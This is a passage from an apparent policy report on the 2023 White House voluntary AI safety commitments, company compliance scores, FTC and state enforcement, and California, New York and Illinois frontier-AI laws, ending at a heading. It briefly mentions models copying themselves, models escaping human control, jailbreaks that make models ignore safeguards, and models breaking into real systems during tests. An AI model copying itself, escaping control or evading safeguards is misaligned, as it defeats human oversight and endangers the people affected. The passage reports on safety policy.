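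Because the commitments lack measures, even careful readers can disagree about whether a company has kept them. To judge the companies, Wang and colleagues had to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. Two of the researchers then independently scored every company on every test, and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 results. They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments and on differences in how much detail companies published. A company and a government official could easily disagree in good faith at least as often.

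Fist suggested giving companies a way to prove they had kept each promise, because a company can have a security measure that is too weak to stop a thief. The White House didn't adopt such a method for the second round of promises in September.

### Legal consequences of a broken promise

The commitments include no penalties, but consumer law could supply them, since the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. The law firm Kelley Drye argued that the commitments were public promises because senior figures from each company had endorsed them at the White House. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had also written about the commitments or related safety measures on their websites. The firm cited cases in which the FTC had challenged companies' claims to follow an industry's voluntary advertising rules. It thought the promises on testing and on reporting a model's limits were already specific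 enough to enforce.

Suppose a company's website promises that outside experts will test its major new models, and the company then releases one that no outsider has tested. The company might argue that the model was weaker than GPT-4 and therefore out of scope. That defence could fail if the website didn't mention the limit, since an ordinary consumer is unlikely to have read the scope clause. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to affect consumers' choices, which is easier for a promise about a chatbot's safety than for one about how a company stores its weights. It would be hard for the FTC to hold a company to the fact sheet's stronger wording unless the company had adopted that wording.

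The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. It opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023. The academics Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke expected little from the commitments, but told Tech Brew (2023) that they saw the agency as an effective regulator. Its priorities have since changed, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to drop theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, saying that possible misuse by customers did not make the tool illegal.

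The agency still pursues companies for false claims about AI. It approved a final order against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text, and it proposed an order against Air AI, including an $18 million judgment, in a case over promised earnings. A false promise of safety testing would resemble these cases more than Rytr's, so the legal theory still seems to apply after the change of policy. However, none of the cases DiResta describes concerns the 2023 commitments, and an administration that wants fewer burdens on AI developers may not want to bring one.

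State authorities can act without the FTC. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General announced a lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Fortune (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses them of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. The reported allegations are about assurances to users rather than promises to the White House, but the lawsuit shows that a state will use consumer law against a leading developer.

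### The case for flexible promises

Some of the vagueness had a good reason. In 2023 nobody had a reliable way to find all of a model's dangerous abilities, and the commitments describe safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". If the government had fixed a list of tests that July, companies might have kept passing those tests long after better ones existed. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary promises let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and follow similar practices in several countries.

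Written policy on AI goes out of date quickly. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the ideas in a recent House task force report obsolete. He had a political reason to say so, since Congress had failed to agree on a law and the president opposed one. But the July 2023 scope clause also became dated quickly, because it tied the promises to GPT-4 and competing models, which newer ones soon surpassed.

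The White House could, however, have let each company choose its own tests and still required it to publish, after six months, what it had done about each promise. Wang and colleagues recommend such a report. It would not have needed a new law or agreement on which tests were best. The Biden administration also showed in 2024 that it could fit promises to particular companies. In a separate set of commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they ran different platforms.

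## Whether the companies kept their promises

The White House put nobody in charge of checking the 2023 commitments, so journalists and academics did it from outside. The most thorough check, by Wang and colleagues, covers public evidence up to the end of 2024. By then the sixteen companies had documented about half of what the researchers took the commitments to require. A company that documented little may have broken its promises or kept them without telling anyone.

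### The first anniversary

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers what they had done about each promise. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that the companies had taken some technical steps, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had invested in safety research. There was less evidence that they shared information, rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws or published adequate reports. Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer quoted by the magazine, thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi, *Hickok*, 2024).

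Transformer published a second review, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, around the same time. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders who reported flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta apparently did not test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

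Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower said staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The promise on red-teaming was worded so loosely that this may not have broken it.

Heikkilä relied on the companies' brief replies, and Transformer largely on critics. Neither scored the companies against a common list of requirements, so their reviews are of little use for comparing companies.

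### Thirty tests for sixteen companies

In August 2025 Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani published scores for all sixteen signers on their 30 yes-or-no tests, two to seven for each commitment. They looked for evidence in the companies' own publications, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point for each test that its documents showed it had passed. If a test concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1.

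OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 points (83.3%). It failed the tests on detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, describing appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI.

| Company | Tests passed | Score | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | Yes |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | Yes |
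| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | Yes |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | Yes |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | Yes |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | No |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | No |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | No |
| Palantir | 14 | 46.7% | No |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | No |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40.0% | No |
| Adobe | 11 | 36.7% | No |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | No |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | No |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | No |

The companies passed 256 of 480 tests, which gives the mean of 53.3% that Wang and colleagues report. The table uses their test-by-test results, but in the text of the study they put Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% each, which would lower the mean to 52.5%. The table credits Scale AI with one more pass than the text does, for sharing information with other companies, although the researchers wrote in their explanation of that test that the company failed it. Palantir's three extra passes concern model weights.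 Apple had the least time to produce evidence, because it signed five months before the cutoff.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The first seven signers also did better than the eight that followed in September 2023, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. But this is largely the same finding, because all six Forum members were among the first seven signers. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the September group's average.

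Members automatically earned two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Leaving out those two tests shrinks the gap between members and other companies only from 33.7 to 30.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signers' businesses better. That seems likely, since a company whose main product is a powerful general-purpose model has more reason to run a red team than one that sells business software.

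### Strong and weak commitments

| Commitment | Tests per company | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
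| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |

The score for watermarking is high partly because eight companies, including Anthropic and IBM, received all four points for having flagship models that did not produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%, still better than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the only company with no points. It had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.

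Passes on tests that did not apply also raise the companies' overall scores. Inflection passed 11 of 30 tests, or 37%, but four of those passes were for watermarks it had no need to make. It passed seven of the other 26 tests, or 27%. Excluding every test that a company passed only because the test did not apply lowers the overall pass rate from 53% to just under 50%.

**The security of model weights** had the lowest average score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three tests, Amazon and Google each passed one, and the other eleven companies passed none. That makes 8 passes out of a possible 48, or 17%. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The higher figure includes three points that their appendix awards Palantir by default because the company did not seem to develop frontier models. The lower figure is better because Palantir showed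 no evidence of protecting weights, and because it fits the researchers' statement that eleven companies scored zero.

Some of those zeros are less alarming because Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI publish the weights of the models on which the researchers judged them, so nobody needs to steal those weights. The promise still matters for models that these companies have yet to release.

The score for rewarding people who report flaws is probably too low. Companies had promised either to start a new programme or to add AI to an existing one. The researchers scored these as two separate tests, so a company that kept its promise could get only half marks. Eight of the sixteen companies passed at least one test, so the score would be 50% if passing either were enough.

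Gaps in red-teaming are harder to excuse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger listed in the commitments. Microsoft and Meta fell short partly because both the researchers and Stein-Perlman found no sign that either company had tested for self-copying.

In their public reporting, companies did best on the items that were least risky for them to disclose. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, and fifteen listed forbidden uses. Only five published tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming). Amazon, for example, described several kinds of red-teaming but did not give the results.

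No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft had made a series with the comedian Trevor Noah about AI and global problems, but the researchers wanted a sustained effort. OpenAI and Microsoft had also started a $2 million fund for AI education. The researchers gave OpenAI no point for the fund because it was meant to explain what AI can do, but not its limits or effects.

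### How much the scores prove

A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret scores zero, the same as a company that leaves its weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, but they argue that the companies made their promises publicly, had spoken in favour of transparency and could raise their scores by disclosing more. They also note that for each security test, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably reveal more without harm.

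A company can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to evade it, which is a good argument for disclosure. But silence isn't evidence of a broken promise, so the zeros on security are best read as "unknown".

The researchers also scored some companies generously. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI received credit for outside red-teaming because they took part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the promise covers every major release within scope. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. They add that promises this vague may not be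 meaningful.

They applied that minimum unevenly. According to their appendix, Salesforce reported two outside red-teaming exercises but failed the test because it gave too little detail. Google passed the test on reporting limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, while OpenAI failed it despite describing several safety problems with o1.

The two researchers who first scored the companies agreed on 363 of the 480 results, or 75.6%. If each had answered yes about half the time, they would have agreed on about 240 by chance. All four researchers settled the remaining 117 through discussion. That is about seven per company, so a lead of one or two points means little.

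OpenAI's first place may depend on two disputed points. Wang and colleagues gave the company both points for rewarding people who report flaws, and wrote that its programme covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the programme excluded them. Their source dates from 2023, a year before his criticism, so a later rule change doesn't explain the contradiction. If he was right and OpenAI lost both points, it would fall to 23 and Anthropic would lead.

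The scores are also weak evidence of whether the promises changed anything, because some companies earned points for earlier work and would have earned them without signing. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned points for the red-teaming challenge in August 2023, a month before they signed. Meta passed two tests with climate and education projects it had described in 2022, and the source for Salesforce's work on child protection dates from 2019.

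A few signs suggest that the promises influenced the companies. Inflection, which had no bounty programme, started a pilot. When Google began rewarding people who found ways to attack its generative AI, it titled the announcement "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI". But companies may say they are keeping a promise when they do something they had already planned. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need scores for the same companies before July 2023, or for similar companies that never signed, and Wang and colleagues have neither.

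Their three recommendations would make future promises easier to judge:

- **Precision.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Targeting.** Governments should fit promises to each company, or to its role in developing and supplying AI.
- **Public verification.** Companies should report regularly on what they have done, including what they changed because of the promise.

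The third would help most, since it addresses both silence and the question of influence. Wang and colleagues point to a web page where Anthropic listed its commitments beside the actions it had taken as a model. But a company's own report isn't enough, because outsiders need to be able to dispute its claims. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted that only as public reporting.

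### Conduct since the end of 2024

Some companies continued to endorse the promises after President Biden left office. In a 2025 letter released by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, Amazon wrote that it still invested in safety "in line with those commitments", including red-teaming and work on content provenance. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described strict access controls, tests of its defences against intruders and a bounty programme.

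Both companies were describing their own efforts, and we can't tell from their statements whether those efforts were good enough. The 2023 promise was meant to encourage the search for unsafe behaviour in models, but OpenAI said its bounty programme was meant to protect "training environments and high value algorithmic secrets", which is closer to ordinary computer security.

Anthropic removed several promises from its website in early 2025. This showed that a page a company controls can help outsiders check its conduct only as long as the company keeps it up.

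Google and OpenAI also became less consistent about publishing safety reports in spring 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Neither was clearly a breach, because the 2023 commitments set no deadline for reports and exempt weaker models. But people who used Gemini in those first weeks did so without the information the model card was supposed to give them.

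Government access to models has improved. By the end of 2024, only two of the sixteen companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had passed the test on sharing information with governments, because of their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft made agreements in May 2026 and would probably pass by the same standard, which would bring the total to four. A company can pass even if it ignores what the government's testers find.

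## From voluntary promises to binding rules

Three months after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, President Biden turned some of their promises into legal duties by executive order. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress has passed nothing to replace it. The main binding American rules on the safety of the most capable models now come from California, New York and Illinois.

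### The executive order of October 2023

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30, told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies that were developing very powerful models or intended to. Each company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that work from attackers
- who held the model weights, and how the company guarded them
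- the results of its red-teaming, and what it had done to make the model safer

The order required the reports under the Defense Production Act, so it justified them as a way to secure reliable AI for national defence and critical infrastructure.

Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10²⁶ in just under twelve days.

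A fixed limit on the number of training operations is easier to apply than the scope clause of the 2023 commitments, because a developer can estimate that number before training starts and doesn't have to compare its model with anyone else's.

This part of the order required companies to report their tests but not to run any. Until NIST issued guidance, a company had to hand over the results of any red-teaming it had done on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-copying. This part also gave Commerce no power to stop a release, and the reports went to the government rather than the public. Still, officials would have learned how companies protected their model weights, which Wang and colleagues could not establish for most signers.

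President Trump revoked the order, including its instruction to demand these reports, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quotes the revoking order's title, which referred to "Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced models, which the Congressional Research Service describes as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licences or approval before release.

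### More promises abroad

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves. The 2023 commitments had not made release depend on test results.

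A company that keeps this promise may have to hold back while its rivals go ahead. Anthropic, which had published a framework before the Seoul summit, warned California legislators in September 2025 that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Governments and companies made another set of promises in Paris on November 9, 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine national signatories, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign. The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training. They agreed to support independent evaluation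 only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The declaration sets no penalties or deadlines. Its signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this adds little in countries without such standards.

### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature tried to go well beyond the companies' promises by passing SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models above the 10²⁶ threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an outside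 auditor.

A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. If a model caused deaths, injuries or damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

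Supporters of SB 1047 openly cited public opinion in its favour. Wiener told KQED that the public wanted both innovation and safety. While Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor, publicised a survey in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Poll results depended heavily on how the bill was described, but AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, which used questions worded jointly with an opponent of the bill, still found more than six in ten Californian voters in favour.

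Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it unreasonable to apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, and he wanted rules based on more evidence. He did not mention the polls, and his main remark about the public was that the bill could give people "a false sense of security".

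Governor Newsom vetoed the AI bill but agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied in a statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Teri Olle, who directed one of the bill's sponsoring groups, called the veto evidence of a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action".

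Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, did oppose the bill. Newsom also began the case in his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The bill he signed exactly a year later is the best check on his stated reasons.

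### Why SB 53 passed

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report recommended openness about safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. In July 2025, Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill, to follow these recommendations.

The bill's supporters weakened it further in the legislature. According to the Assembly committee, they responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The state senate gave the bill final approval by 29 to 8 on September 13 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

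SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its strictest duties for companies with high revenues. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it singled out the largest models, he should have disliked SB 53 for the same reason. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups criticised SB 53's focus on large companies in a joint letter, which quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on developer size.

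SB 53 does answer some of his other objections. It drew on an expert report, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to its definitions every year. But the largest difference is that it demands much less. It doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, create a new board, require audits or set special penalties for harm. The burden on developers therefore explains the two decisions better than the choice of threshold.

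Industry support probably helped too. Anthropic backed SB 53 and told legislators that the bill replaced the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill with disclosure. The company said that it and its main competitors already followed most of the practices SB 53 required.

When Newsom signed SB 53, he said the law "builds public trust" while letting the industry thrive (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Building trust is a different aim from doing what voters ask, because a governor could want people to trust AI so that they use it, whether or not they had asked for a law. The announcement also gave Congress's failure to act as a reason for the law.

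The companies' earlier promises had a clearer influence on the bill. Encode AI (2025), one of its sponsors, said the bill "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

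### What SB 53 requires

The law has applied since January 2026 to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has begun to. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵, to identify models that may pose systemic risks. California's strictest duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each of them must:

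- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part
- send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company

Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report with each model. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk.

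The framework only has to deal with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. Job losses, the most common public fear about AI, fall outside the definition, as do most scams and faked pictures.

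Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue says in its framework that outside experts will have four weeks to test each new model, then releases one after a single week. The 2023 commitments set no specific penalty for this, but SB 53 lets the attorney general sue the company for breaking its own framework and seek up to $1 million, or about 26 minutes of its revenue.

The company could also avoid the lawsuit by shortening the testing period in its framework before the release. SB 53 would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but sets no minimum testing period. The law does not forbid a company from weakening its framework in this way, and it was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause.

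SB 53 has other gaps. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or bodily injury, so a company could learn of a theft and have no duty under this law to report it. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish a required report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

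New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The original New York bill was much tougher than California's, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Like SB 1047, it would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. WAMC (2025) reports that industry lobbyists pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to remove this ban, and she did.

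Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's, according to City & State New York (2025), and legislators won back only a handful of stricter terms. She signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

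The final act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish detailed safety plans, follow them, and report incidents within 72 hours of learning of one or having good reason to believe one has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the act and can write further rules. This rulemaking power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office can make the duties more specific without a new statute. The final act omits the original bill's protections for whistleblowers.

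The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, appealed more to the public's right to control AI than to public opinion. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Bores said people, rather than a handful of AI giants, should be in charge of the future. The announcement cited experts' warnings but no polls. It also said technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, an effort that partly succeeded.

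### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. It follows the California and New York laws in most respects but adds yearly audits by independent third parties, which begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Americans tell pollsters they trust independent experts more than companies to oversee AI, and of the three laws, Illinois's comes closest to what they say they want.

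California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine also presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California. The audits are therefore the more important difference between the two states.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
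| Yearly revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |
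| Enforced by | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

According to the sponsors' announcement, New York's fine is higher for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a cap of $1 million per violation.

The Illinois bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to NBC News figures relayed by the blog AnIntent. These margins fit polls in which voters of both parties favour regulation. But according to the news aggregator Particle News, OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the bill, so legislators could vote for it without opposing the best-known developers. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which, like the Illinois bill, required audits, but also banned risky releases and set heavier penalties.

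Legislators also wanted to set a national standard. They estimated that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### The industry's case against state rules

A company that operates nationwide may have to follow many different state laws, which the industry calls a patchwork. Even Anthropic said it would prefer one federal law to a separate law in each state. In December 2025 the White House (2025) used similar reasoning in an order seeking federal standards that would override conflicting state laws.

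The sponsors replied that Congress had not acted and that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. The three laws are similar enough to weaken the objection. When Hochul brought New York's act close to California's, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change as a step away from a patchwork. SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's if the state finds the federal rule at least as strict. Where the laws differ, a company can usually comply with all three by meeting the strictest requirements, which are incident reports within 72 hours and yearly audits.

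The joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made more specific complaints about SB 53. Some are easier to answer than others:

- **Paperwork.** The letter said a company could face a $1 million fine for a clerical error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The law makes the fine depend on how serious the violation is, but it gives companies no such period.
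- **Deadlines.** A company may not know all the facts within 15 days. It can, however, file a first report on time and amend it later.
- **Secrets.** Criminals or hostile governments might steal the risk summaries that companies send to the state. The law keeps these from the public and restricts which officials can see them, but a single office that holds every large developer's summaries would still be an attractive target.
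- **Whistleblowers.** The groups said existing law already protected employees. Much of that law covers reports of illegal conduct, as the working group had noted, and a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

The groups also said that SB 53 ignored small developers of dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is a fair criticism of the law's logic, and the legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies might need regulation later. But covering them now would burden start-ups, an objection that opponents had raised against SB 1047.

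The underlying disagreement is about whether companies can regulate themselves. Supporters of SB 1047 told KQED that Silicon Valley had already failed to regulate itself on privacy and on hate speech on social media. The record of the 2023 commitments partly supports them, since the companies documented only about half of what Wang and colleagues looked for.

### The eight promises beside the law

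The table compares each 2023 promise with the three state laws and includes one other California statute where it applies. The duties in the New York and Illinois laws begin in 2027.

| 2023 promise | What state law requires | What is still voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks; California and New York make them follow their plans; Illinois adds audits from 2028 | The choice of tests; tests for bias |
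| Information sharing | Reports of serious incidents to the state | Warnings to other companies |
| Security of model weights | California and New York require a published plan for protecting models from theft, which the company must follow | The level of protection |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Nothing, though members of the public can report serious incidents to California | Bounties and prizes |
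| Watermarking and provenance | Nothing in the three laws; SB 942, a separate California law of 2024, deals with marks in images, video and sound | Marks on text |
| Public reporting | California requires a report with each new frontier model | Findings on fairness and bias |
| Research on societal risks | Nothing | The whole promise |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Nothing from companies; California plans a public computing cluster for researchers, if it funds one | The whole promise |

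Public reporting has changed most. California now requires the report by the day of release, so a delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would be a violation for a model above the threshold. The requirement depends on the computing power used to train the model, so a developer can't avoid it by saying, as OpenAI did of GPT-4.1, that the model is not at the frontier.

If the 2023 promises can end one at a time as regulations replace them, a company could argue that California has already released it from the promise on public reporting. That argument would be weaker for the promise to protect model weights, because SB 53 lets each company decide how well to protect them. No state law has replaced the promises on bounties and research, so those promises still apply.

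## The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office. Twenty months later, on September 29, 2026, he and the heads of six AI companies signed a safety agreement. He still opposed regulation, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that earlier that day he had promised neither to limit the technology's development nor to support calls for "guardrails". But over the preceding months AI models had become much better at breaking into computers, and several had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

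### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. By early May the White House was preparing to become "a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21, with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event. Fortune (2026) reports that he disliked the text and feared it would "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version on June 2 without a ceremony. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the abandoned draft as a plan for 90 days of mandatory testing, while Fortune describes it as voluntary.

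According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the final order had three parts: better cybersecurity for government and critical infrastructure, a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and more prosecutions of crimes committed with AI. Under the framework, companies would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* adds that a classified benchmark would determine which models qualified.

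The order gave the government no power to stop a launch (Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*). A company could decline the review, or accept it and ignore the findings. The order also barred officials from treating the framework as authority to require licences or approval before release (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

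In June, however, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The administration evidently objected to general rules for the industry rather than to compulsion itself, since it used existing powers when it was worried about a particular model.

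On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to settle how the voluntary reviews would work. The administration finished the framework but didn't publish it. Smaller AI developers were unhappy about this, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Without the text, the public could not tell what the companies had agreed to or whether they were doing it.

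### The summer's break-ins

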